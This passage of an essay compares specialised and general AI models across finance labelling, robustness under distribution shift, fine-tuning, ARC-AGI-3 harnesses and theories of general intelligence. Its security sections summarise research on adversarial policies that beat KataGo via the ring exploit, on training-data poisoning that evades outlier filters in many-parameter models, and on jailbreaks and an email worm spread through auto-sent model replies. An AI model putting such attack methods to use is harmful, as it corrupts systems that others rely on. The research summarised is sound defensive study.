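| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| With ordinary GRPO | 73.5% |
| With the full method | 84.7% |
| Full method without interleaved batches | 72.2% |
| Full method without the new loss function | 74.6% |
| Full method without a teacher model | 72.4% |

With interleaving, each batch of training examples contains only one task, and the task changes from batch to batch. The new loss function changes how strongly a single batch can alter the model. The teacher is an earlier version of the model, replaced whenever a newer version gets the highest score so far on a validation set. Training penalises answers to which the teacher assigns a low probability. If Bridgewater had left out any one of these techniques, its specialist would have done worse than GPT 5.5.

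Bridgewater first had to correct its training data. It began with labels from outside contractors, but many were wrong, so models trained on them performed poorly. Having investors check every document would have cost too much. The team instead trained a model on the contractors' labels and ran it on the same documents. Where the model disagreed with a label, either the document was hard to judge or the label was wrong, and the team sent only those documents to the investors.

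These labels recorded judgements that the general models could not have learned from public text. For example, the investors considered an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, but one about his threat of new tariffs on China highly relevant, although both are about geopolitics and finance. They made such decisions easily but had trouble explaining them. Written instructions include only what an expert can put into words, so they miss part of the judgement that thousands of decisions record. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* concludes that large amounts of private data and expertise remain outside the leading models, and that firms have good reason to keep them out.

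The Decoder also points out that the comparison was not independent, since both companies have an interest in the result. Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors. The firm wanted that agreement, but it doesn't prove that the specialist analyses markets better. A general model might give sensible answers about what matters and still lose points because they differ from the investors' answers. It was also only given instructions, while the specialist was trained on the labels. GPT 5.5 might have won if Bridgewater had been able to train it on the same labels.

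### How long the advantage lasts

In programming, the specialist's advantage lasted about five months, from the contest in September 2024 to OpenAI's report on o3. C1-4B was already behind the best general models when its makers published it. AI companies want their general models to have both specialists' skills, and both skills have many public problems and automatic ways of checking answers. A specialist in such a skill therefore has to compete with the next general model, whose developer can spend part of the training budget on the same skill.

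Bridgewater's task is different because the AI companies don't have the answers to train on. Thinking Machines reports that GPT 5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT 5.2 on the six tasks and cost 43 per cent more. Better general models could still close the gap by making better use of instructions and examples, and the June figures don't cover models released since.

The most recent comparison is *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), published in November by Noeri, a company with a commercial interest in the result. The paper claims that the systems Noeri specialises from open models outperform Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on eight sets of professional tasks, but its figures support this for five of them. The largest lead is in legal work, where Noeri's system completed 40.5 per cent of the tasks at 92 cents each, and Claude completed 18.5 per cent at $6.40 each. Noeri's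 systems tied with Claude on medical records and with GPT-6.2 Sol on drug discovery, and were slightly behind GPT-6.2 Sol on biology research, with 80.0 per cent against 81.4.

Noeri also reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the open models it uses, scored 48.7 per cent by itself on a test of finance and law and 66.0 per cent in Noeri's system, which changes the data, the harness and the model together. These results are still a seller's claims, but if independent tests confirm them, specialisation can still beat general models that are only months old, even on tasks from public benchmarks.

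The evidence so far favours specialising when the owner has reliable examples of judgements that are not public, and when the task comes up often enough for a lower running cost to matter. Specialising is a poor investment when the makers of general models are already working on the weakness it would fix, unless a few months' lead is valuable. When a better open model appears, the owner can train it on the same examples, so they may remain useful for much longer than any one specialist. It is worth keeping some examples out of training to test whether a new general model can do the task well enough without specialising.

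## What happens when conditions change

Firms usually test a system on examples that were kept out of training but come from the same source as the training data, so the results show how the system performs in familiar conditions. Conditions can change in several ways. The inputs may change while the task stays the same, as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. An opponent may choose inputs to make the system fail. The system may also be given a task it wasn't prepared for. A system can perform well under one of these changes and poorly under another.

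Different kinds of change in conditions need different measurements. Suppose a Go program blunders in one position in a million. If positions come up by chance, the blunder hardly affects the program's average score, which is a fair guide to its performance. But if an opponent knows how to reach that position, the program may lose every game, which its average score would not show. For an unfamiliar task, the relevant measure is how quickly the system learns it.

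### Different inputs for the same task

A strong model usually beats a weak one under changed conditions too, so a high score there does not show that the model copes unusually well with change. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. It is a model's accuracy under a distribution shift minus the accuracy that its ordinary test score predicts:

effective robustness = A(shifted) − P(A(ordinary))

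The prediction P comes from testing many other models in both conditions and fitting a line or curve to their results.

Suppose models typically lose 20 points under a certain shift. A specialist scores 95 per cent on the ordinary test and 60 per cent under the shift. That is 15 points below the predicted 75, so its effective robustness is −15 points. A generalist scores 90 per cent on the ordinary test and 80 per cent under the shift. That is 10 points above the predicted 70, so its effective robustness is +10 points.

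Which system is more accurate in use depends on the share of shifted cases, p. They are equally accurate when

95(1 − p) + 60p = 90(1 − p) + 80p

which gives p = 0.2. The generalist is better if more than 20 per cent of cases are shifted.

| Share of shifted cases | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

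The break-even share is the specialist's lead in ordinary cases divided by the sum of the two leads, here 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. It is lower if mistakes in shifted cases cost more. If each costs four times as much as an ordinary mistake, the generalist is the better choice once about 6 per cent of cases are shifted. In practice, nobody knows in advance what share of cases will be shifted. A firm that estimates it from last year's cases is assuming that this year's will be similar.

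Research on effective robustness began with image classifiers. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them and found that most lay close to a single trend. Techniques that protected a model against artificial changes, such as blurring, rarely helped with natural ones. A year later, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, was an exception to this trend. It equalled ResNet-101's 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, although only ResNet-101 had been trained on that collection. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2 per cent.

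Zhouxing Shi and colleagues objected in 2023 that ImageNet represents ordinary conditions only for a network trained on it. The web contains plenty of sketches, so sketches may not have been a shift for CLIP. When Shi's team based the prediction on tests that also covered the training data of CLIP-like models, those models' advantage shrank. The same problem affects comparisons with today's general models, whose makers rarely publish what they trained on. Someone who only wants to classify sketches needn't care why CLIP is good at them, but the result doesn't show how CLIP would do on something that is new to it too.

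In a more recent case, the puzzle-trained chess model C1-4B did worse on ordinary positions than on puzzles, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did better. Two models are too few to fit the trend needed to calculate C1-4B's effective robustness.

### Damage from fine-tuning

C1-4B began as a general model, and fine-tuning can make such a model less robust. Suppose a delivery's correct price is its weight plus its distance, in suitable units, and a courier firm has a model that already measures both correctly. The firm adds an output multiplier, which starts at zero, and fine-tunes the whole model on deliveries within one street, where the distance is almost zero.

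Training raises the multiplier and the strength of the weight measurement together until their product is 1, which makes local prices exactly right. If the training steps are small, the multiplier ends at about 0.79 and the strength at about 1.27. Training on these examples does not affect the strength of the distance measurement, which stays at 1, so the model counts only 79 per cent of the distance. For a parcel with a weight of 2 and a distance of 10, it gives a price of 9.9 instead of 12. If the firm had trained only the multiplier, the multiplier would have risen to 1 and both kinds of price would be right.

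Ananya Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that this distortion occurs in simple networks, and measured it in image models. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave 2 points more accuracy than training only the output layer in ordinary conditions, but 7 points less when conditions changed. Training the output layer first and then the whole network did better than either method, because little error remained by the time the deeper layers were trained.

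Fine-tuning can also erase skills unrelated to the new task, because those skills depend on some of the same parameters. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's older skills than supervised fine-tuning did, even when both methods had taught the new task about equally well. Models forgot more when their answers to the new task had moved further from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a solution close to them.

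Forgetting is not always severe. MedGemma, for example, performed only slightly worse on general tests. A developer who used LoRA can also undo the forgetting by detaching the extra parameters, but this removes the specialised skill too.

Another remedy is to average the parameters from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ(before) + α × θ(after)

θ stands for all the model's parameters, and α sets how much of the change to keep. Suppose the error on the new task grows with the square of the distance from the fine-tuned parameters, and the error on shifted inputs grows with the square of the distance from the original ones. Halfway between the two sets of parameters, each error is a quarter of what it would be at the opposite end. Averaging the two sets therefore keeps three quarters of the benefit of fine-tuning and undoes three quarters of the damage.

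Errors in real networks do not follow such a simple rule, but versions of a model fine-tuned from the same starting point are often similar enough for averaging to work. Averaging two separately trained networks usually produces nonsense, because the same parameter has a different function in each. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged CLIP's parameters from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier fine-tuning methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet itself.

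Developers of language models have since adopted averaging, though largely to combine skills. Cohere, for example, built its 2025 model Command A partly by merging versions it had fine-tuned for different subjects. This doesn't show how much robustness averaging restores in a large language model, which may behave differently from CLIP.

### Attacks on Go programs

An opponent looks for the inputs a system handles worst, which an ordinary test may never include. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games with KataGo at superhuman settings.

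The attack on KataGo wins by exploiting an error in how the program judges certain groups of stones, rather than by playing Go well. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save.

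The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training against them. People can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play. Self-play presumably produces few such rings, because neither side gains from building one, so these programs had little chance to learn about them.

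KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the updated program, and it won 91 per cent of the time. They then ran nine further rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the existing attacker, and a new attacker learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final attacker still won 81 per cent of the time.

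One possible explanation was that KataGo's network mainly passes information between neighbouring points, and so fails to track a long ring. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat that program in 78 per cent of games. Some of the defences had worked against known attacks, but none worked against a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

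Neither specialisation nor great strength in ordinary games made these Go programs robust, even though Go's exact rules, single narrow task and as much practice data as developers choose to generate should make robustness easy to achieve. A general model would not necessarily be safer. General models play board games much less well, and chessbenchllm predicts that people will exploit their systematic weaknesses too.

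### Unfamiliar games

Unlike KataGo, which already had the rules of Go, systems tested on ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules themselves. The benchmark, which succeeds the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

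The score depends on how few actions a system needs. For each level, it is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Reasoning between actions is free, so the score rewards a system for thinking before it acts. It also means that the percentages aren't comparable with those for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which simply count correct answers.

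When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the foundation's revised figures. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43 and 0.18 per cent respectively. Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent about two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

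According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. The table shows the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

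| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Where both harnesses solved a game, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. A likely explanation is that, without the adapter, Astra spent much of its reasoning working out again what it had understood a few moves earlier. If so, most of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per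 cent is due to memory rather than difficulty in discovering the rules.

OpenAI had found the same weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's own test, Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent with two settings that kept the reasoning and condensed the history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

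Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, including one by TNW, which later acknowledged this. A fair comparison would be 62.7 with 7.8, or roughly 99.9 with 38.3. Astra is well ahead either way, but comparing 99.9 with 7.8 exaggerates the gap.

Memory is useful for nearly any long task, so a harness that supplies it doesn't turn a general model into a specialist. Chollet similarly accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and cost are public. He rules out a harness built for the benchmark or built with knowledge of its format.

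With a hand-crafted harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. The model could apply the strategy the designers had worked out for the first game, but that strategy was useless in the second. This is the clearest case here of a specialist failing because the task changed, although the specialised part was the harness software, not the model.

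The games in ARC-AGI-3 may also have become more familiar to newer models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 was the first leading Claude model developed after the test's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did about as well as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than the older Opus 4.8.

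Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't establish what Anthropic did. Gains from such training would still have some value, since a person who has played many video games also learns a new one faster. But a high score would then reflect both an ability to adapt and preparation for this kind of game, in unknown proportions.

By November 2026, the leading models were scoring at or near the maximum on the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the Provider Adapter result. These scores therefore shouldn't be read as a rise from 62.7.

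Other general models remain far behind, including some that do well on the older puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44 per cent and Inkling 2.55 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the harness, and the squared formula exaggerates differences in efficiency. Still, Inkling's scores on the static puzzles were a poor guide to its result on ARC-AGI-3.

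### The security case for specialisation

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that general models are easier to attack than specialised ones, even if they are becoming better at unfamiliar tasks. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. In practice, building one takes a very large model and highly varied data, mostly from the web, and they believe that both help an attacker.

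The number of parameters in a model affects defences against *poisoning*, where an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. The leading defences discard examples that look unusual, but with many parameters, honest examples are also widely scattered. Suppose each example would change every parameter, and the changes from an honest example typically differ from the average by about 1 per parameter, at random. The overall distance from the average grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is about 1 with one parameter and about 100 with 10,000.

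An attacker can then put the whole distance of 100 into a single parameter without being farther from the average than anyone else. If one proposal in a hundred is poisoned this way, the average for that parameter moves by 1, compared with only 0.01 in the one-parameter case. Checking every parameter separately would catch this attack, but an attacker can instead spread the change over a chosen combination of parameters, and checking the possible combinations takes much more data and computing.

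Mixed data makes the defender's work even harder, because a harmful document stands out less in a varied collection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that learning from pooled data can improve estimates for every task but also spreads the effects of poisoning. In the example of the two towns, false delivery times from one town would distort both estimates. Long inputs also give an attacker more room for a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

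KataGo counts against this argument. It has one task, which it learned mainly from its own games instead of the web, and it takes no written prompts. This rules out most of the listed ways to attack a system, yet attackers still beat it. Narrowness therefore doesn't protect a system from an opponent who can choose its inputs.

The argument about parameters also concerns a model's size rather than its generality. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters. They would call it specialised, yet it would be as exposed to poisoning as a general model of that size, and perhaps more, because fake accounts can feed it false preferences every day. A small specialised model avoids some of this risk if its makers train it from scratch on data they have checked. One fine-tuned from a general model may inherit the effects of any poisoned data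 the general model was trained on.

Their argument about limiting damage is much stronger. They recommend building complex systems from modules that each have one precisely defined job and only the access needed to do it. SHA-256, a standard function for computing a digital fingerprint of a file, does so little that researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. A model that sorts email needs to read messages but not send them, so an attacker who takes control of it can missort the mail but can't email everyone in the address book.

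Limiting a module's access is not enough if other software acts on its output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of an attacker spreading a worm by email through a language model whose replies are sent automatically. The protection that limited access does give comes from narrow use and doesn't require a specialised model, since an owner can restrict a general model to one job and withhold every tool the job doesn't need.

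They also recognise that specialisation can go too far. Biologists use the word *hypertelia* for organs that have grown beyond their usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a tool fitted too closely to one setting may not work in another. This is consistent with the evidence that specialists can fail when conditions change. Their case for specialisation is mostly about attackers and the harm a successful attack can do.

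### Uneven ability

A general model can also fail without an attacker, at tasks that look obvious to a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this even of the most capable systems. AI systems work very differently from brains, so one should expect them to make mistakes in different places. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They deny that a single scale can rank people and machines, because there is no uniquely correct way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments.

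Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study in reply, in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

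Recent results show very uneven ability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Yet Astra had solved nearly every unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, at least when it could keep its reasoning. On a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, and Astra was well behind both.

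The robot results are also evidence of breadth. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most systems built specifically for robot control. The general models ran in the same harness, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 27.6 per cent, so a large gap in a general model's abilities can close quickly. These are the company's own claims, and some specialised systems may still be better.

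Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that one absurd mistake doesn't disprove general intelligence. They are equally cautious about success, since an excellent score on one kind of test, even 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, doesn't justify assumptions about others. But their claim is about whether a system is intelligent, and someone who relies on it needs to know how often it fails and whether an opponent can make it fail. Optical illusions rarely do people much harm, but KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent who knows the ring trick, however reasonable its evaluation may be by its own standards.

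Unfamiliar kinds of mistake are also harder to guard against. A supervisor who has watched a trainee handle difficult cases can usually trust the trainee with easy ones. A general model needs testing on the easy cases too, and the next version may need the same test again, as Opus 5's result on Witness suggests.

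## Why one solution for many environments might require general intelligence

The designers of the harness that worked on only one ARC-AGI-3 game could have added a strategy for a second game, then a third. If new games kept arriving, the designers would eventually do better to build a system that works out each game for itself. Some people go much further and propose that only a generally intelligent system could be a single solution for many unrelated environments. If they are right, a developer could produce general intelligence by choosing the right problem, without first understanding how intelligence works.

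### From stored answers to a general procedure

If a robot that fetches goods in a warehouse will only ever work in one building, its makers can store a list of movements for each shelf, such as 12 metres forward, left, then 3 metres forward. The robot doesn't need a concept of a wall, and having one wouldn't make it faster. Shortcuts like this work well in a single fixed environment because they are easy to build and no case ever comes up that they can't handle. Chess turned out to be such an environment, and Deep Blue won without the general intelligence that many people once expected a machine would need to play well.

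If the company sells the robot to 500 warehouses with different layouts, it can store a set of lists for each. But someone has to prepare every set, and the robot has to recognise which building it is in. A robot that maps a building and plans its own routes takes far more work to develop, but then needs little extra work for each new customer.

If a customer then rearranges its shelves overnight, the stored lists will no longer work there, and having 5,000 sets instead of 500 won't help. The robot that maps and plans can still do the job because it uses a *general procedure*, one method that solves many tasks by working out what to do in each case.

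Handling many environments requires general intelligence only if they differ in their rules, their goals and what the system can observe. The robot's procedure works across warehouses, but it can't negotiate with a supplier. Similarly, a system that has to solve a thousand mazes needs only a general method for solving mazes. If the environments include mazes, card games, broken engines and angry customers, it is hard to think of anything narrower than general reasoning that would handle them all. But a narrower solution may exist that nobody has thought of, as one did for chess.

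### The cost of solving each environment separately

Suppose that a separate solution costs 100 units per environment. A general procedure costs 10,000 units to develop, plus 20 units per environment for exploring it and planning what to do. For N environments, the totals are:

separate solutions = 100N

general procedure = 10,000 + 20N

They are equal when 80N = 10,000, which gives N = 125.

| Environments | Separate solutions | General procedure |
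|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,020 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 125 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 110,000 |

The break-even number is the work needed to develop the general procedure divided by the work it saves per environment. If the procedure needed 90 units per environment instead of 20, it would break even only at 1,000 environments, and if it needed 100 or more, it would never break even. Separate solutions can also share parts. If every solution after the first reused 40 units of earlier work, the break-even number would rise from 125 to 249.

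The two approaches also use resources at different times. A stored solution has to exist before anyone needs it, so the owner must prepare one for every environment that might come up. The general procedure uses 20 units for each environment that does come up. If warehouses vary in 12 respects, with three possibilities for each, there are 531,441 possible warehouses, and preparing a solution for every one would take about 53 million units. A robot that uses the general procedure and visits 500 of them would need only 20,000 units in total.

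The units could be money, programmers' time or a model's capacity. When a company writes software, its managers can compare the totals and choose. Nobody makes this choice for a neural network, so the comparison matters only if training tends to find the solution with the lower total. One reason to expect this is that a compact solution uses only some of the network's parameters. The others can take almost any value, so many more settings of the network produce that solution, and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. Critics reply that common training methods penalise large parameter values rather than long procedures. A model with trillions of parameters may also have room for many shortcuts, so its break-even number could be very high.

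### When the argument holds

Solving many environments might require general intelligence only if a single system has to work in all of them. If the owner can use a different system in each environment, specialised systems are enough, like the separate networks that AlphaZero trained for each board game.

The system also has to work without anyone retuning it for each environment. If an engineer studies every new warehouse and adjusts the robot, the engineer is doing the part of the work that requires intelligence, and the robot's results would be evidence of the engineer's ability to adapt.

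The environments must share some structure. Warehouses have different layouts, but in all of them a robot can't go through walls, and a corridor that was there a minute ago is probably still there. Without such regularities, exploring one part of a building would reveal nothing about the rest, and every procedure would be equally bad on average, by the no-free-lunch theorems.

Failures have to count in every environment, including rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 possible warehouses and the company has stored solutions for 900. The robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which may be good enough to sell. But if the customer cancels after the first failure, the robot has only a 12 per cent chance of keeping the contract through 20 randomly chosen warehouses. A system can have a high average score despite failing in rare environments, but those failures matter much more under a strict requirement.

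The solver also needs enough capacity, because without it a system can respond to many tasks in ways other than becoming general. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025), Turner, Arumugam and colleagues calculated how an agent should behave if it can retain only R bits of information about its situation. D(R) is the smallest average departure from ideal behaviour that such an agent can achieve, and a task's complexity is the smallest R for which D(R) is zero.

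Their agent starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a reward appears in one of two places. If the places are on opposite edges, the agent needs about one bit of information to tell it which way to go. With less, it does badly, in a way that depends on the task. When one reward is closer than the other, an agent with little capacity concentrates on the closer one, especially if that reward also appears more often. When both are equally easy to reach, it goes towards each half the time. When the rewards are in opposite corners, the most complex arrangement, it wanders almost at random. A system that faces many tasks may therefore become a specialist or a poor all-rounder if it can't represent the differences between them.

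If all these conditions are met, the argument proves that a fixed store of answers isn't enough. Beyond a certain number of environments, the store requires more resources than a general procedure, and it has no answers for environments unlike those it covers. The argument doesn't prove that a general procedure exists for a given set of environments, or that training would find it. It also assumes that a procedure which handles enough different environments amounts to general intelligence, but nobody has specified how many environments would be enough or how different they would have to be.

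### Nielsen's question

In his working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, Michael Nielsen asks whether there is a class of problem whose solution would let someone build a truly intelligent machine as a by-product. Researchers call such a problem *AI-complete*. In the Turing test, for example, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Anyone who regards this as a test of intelligence is in effect claiming that imitating a person is AI-complete.

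Nielsen is sceptical, because a perfect solution to one problem may not help much even with closely related problems. A program that classifies images perfectly may be unable to pick out the separate objects in a picture. A program that can do this for still pictures may lose track of the objects in a video when one passes behind another.

One of Nielsen's examples is translation. To translate a novel very well, a system has to follow allusions, wordplay and what one character thinks of another. To translate a difficult mathematics book, it may have to understand the mathematics in some sense. But a system built only to translate can't answer questions about a theorem or prove a new one. Nielsen concludes that no narrowly defined problem is AI-complete, because a system may have the understanding needed for one task but no way to use it for others.

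General language models now translate, answer questions and prove theorems, but this doesn't refute him, because their training included far more than translation. His objection also doesn't apply directly to a problem with many environments, which is broad by design. A system that has to translate a proof in one environment and find one in another needs understanding it can use for more than translation. But any set of environments is limited, and someone who wants a system to do a job outside that set still has to find out whether its abilities carry over.

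### Search as a general procedure

A general procedure might be a form of search, broadly defined as a process that takes a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. The crudest search generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones, which soon becomes impractical. A robot that can move in four directions has 4^10, or about a million, ten-step routes. If it knows it must go through a particular door at the fifth step, it can look for a route to the door and another from the door to the goal. That leaves 2 × 4^5, or 2,048, five-step routes to consider.

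Splitting problems up in this way favours a planner that can accept any goal. Even a robot whose final destination is always the loading bay has to reach the door first, and then perhaps a lift. One planner that can take each of these places as its goal is more compact than three separate planners. A system could therefore acquire a flexible search procedure even if its final goal never changed.

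Search also needs rules of thumb about where to look first. A general method can produce these without bringing specialisation back, by ignoring some of the constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If the robot ignores the walls, the best route is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it decide which corridor to try first. Someone arranging a meeting of busy people can do the same by looking for a free hour and leaving the choice of room until later.

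Such rules usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in most warehouses, but it doesn't help with tasks unrelated to navigation. A system that searches for routes can also store the ones it finds, which gives it some of a specialist's speed in the buildings it visits most.

### Choosing the environments

Training on many environments may not produce a general procedure, even if one would be the best solution, because training proceeds in small steps and a partly learned procedure may perform worse than the alternatives. For example, a robot that has half learned to make maps may do worse than one that has memorised another corridor, so training may keep leading the robot to memorise corridors instead.

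Around 2020, when GPT-3 was new, AI researchers disagreed about how much the choice of environments mattered, and some argued that it would become a bottleneck. Systems trained on chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft had learned only those games, although people had thought each one required intelligence. Anyone who proposed a new set of tasks as the way to general intelligence therefore had to explain why those tasks would lead to it when the games had not.

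Others objected that environments had never been in short supply, and that computing power and better training methods seemed much scarcer. No one had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. Learning systems did badly at the hardest Atari games even though there were dozens of others to train on. OpenAI had so much text that GPT-3 did not go through all of it even once during training.

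The reply was that these examples concern tasks researchers had already chosen, and that other tasks might have led to general ability sooner. If a laboratory suddenly had 10,000 times its computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, but its researchers still didn't know what to train on, environments would be the bottleneck.

Events since then mostly support the people who expected suitable training material to be easy to find. The texts that models learn to predict come from people dealing with an enormous variety of situations, even though predicting text looks like a single task. These texts also contain a language and concepts that early humans had to develop from nothing. General models trained on text later solved nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But developers had to add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they evidently found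 text prediction alone insufficient.

### The evolutionary case for specialised minds

Evolution is an older test of the argument, since animals have to find food, escape predators and raise young in varying conditions. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby think that evolution has mostly produced specialists. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a fixed set of problems well, from *improvisational intelligence*, which also exploits new or temporary conditions. A desert ant that wanders far in search of food and then walks straight home has dedicated intelligence, while the Greeks who built the Trojan horse used improvisational intelligence.

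Cosmides and Tooby argue that one device rarely solves two different problems equally well. The body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons, and neither can do the other's job. They think the same applies to the mind, partly because problems differ in what counts as success. The standards for choosing a good meal are useless for choosing a partner, and experience can't supply the right standards to a mind that has none. They conclude that people must have at least one separate mental program for each kind of problem that has its own standards, and they estimate that there are hundreds or even thousands of these programs.

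A specialised program can also contain knowledge about its problem. For example, young babies expect solid objects not to pass through each other, so they don't have to consider every imaginable kind of world. The rules of logic and probability apply to every subject because they contain no facts about any particular one. A mind with only these rules would have far too many possibilities to search. In Cosmides and Tooby's view, its generality would come with "broad ineptitude".

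Their own examples show how specialised programs fail when conditions change. Human vision corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow both at noon and at sunset. Under the sodium lamps that light many car parks, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown, because no such light existed while the correction was evolving. The visual system has no way of adapting to this distribution shift.

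People improvise far more than other animals. Cosmides and Tooby describe !Kung hunters in southern Africa who poison their arrows with the larvae of a local beetle species. Evolution can't have built in this method, because natural selection works on conditions that last for many generations across most of a species' range, and facts about a particular beetle are too local. Cosmides and Tooby find it puzzling how improvisation could have evolved at all, and note that only one lineage in four billion years has developed it to this degree.

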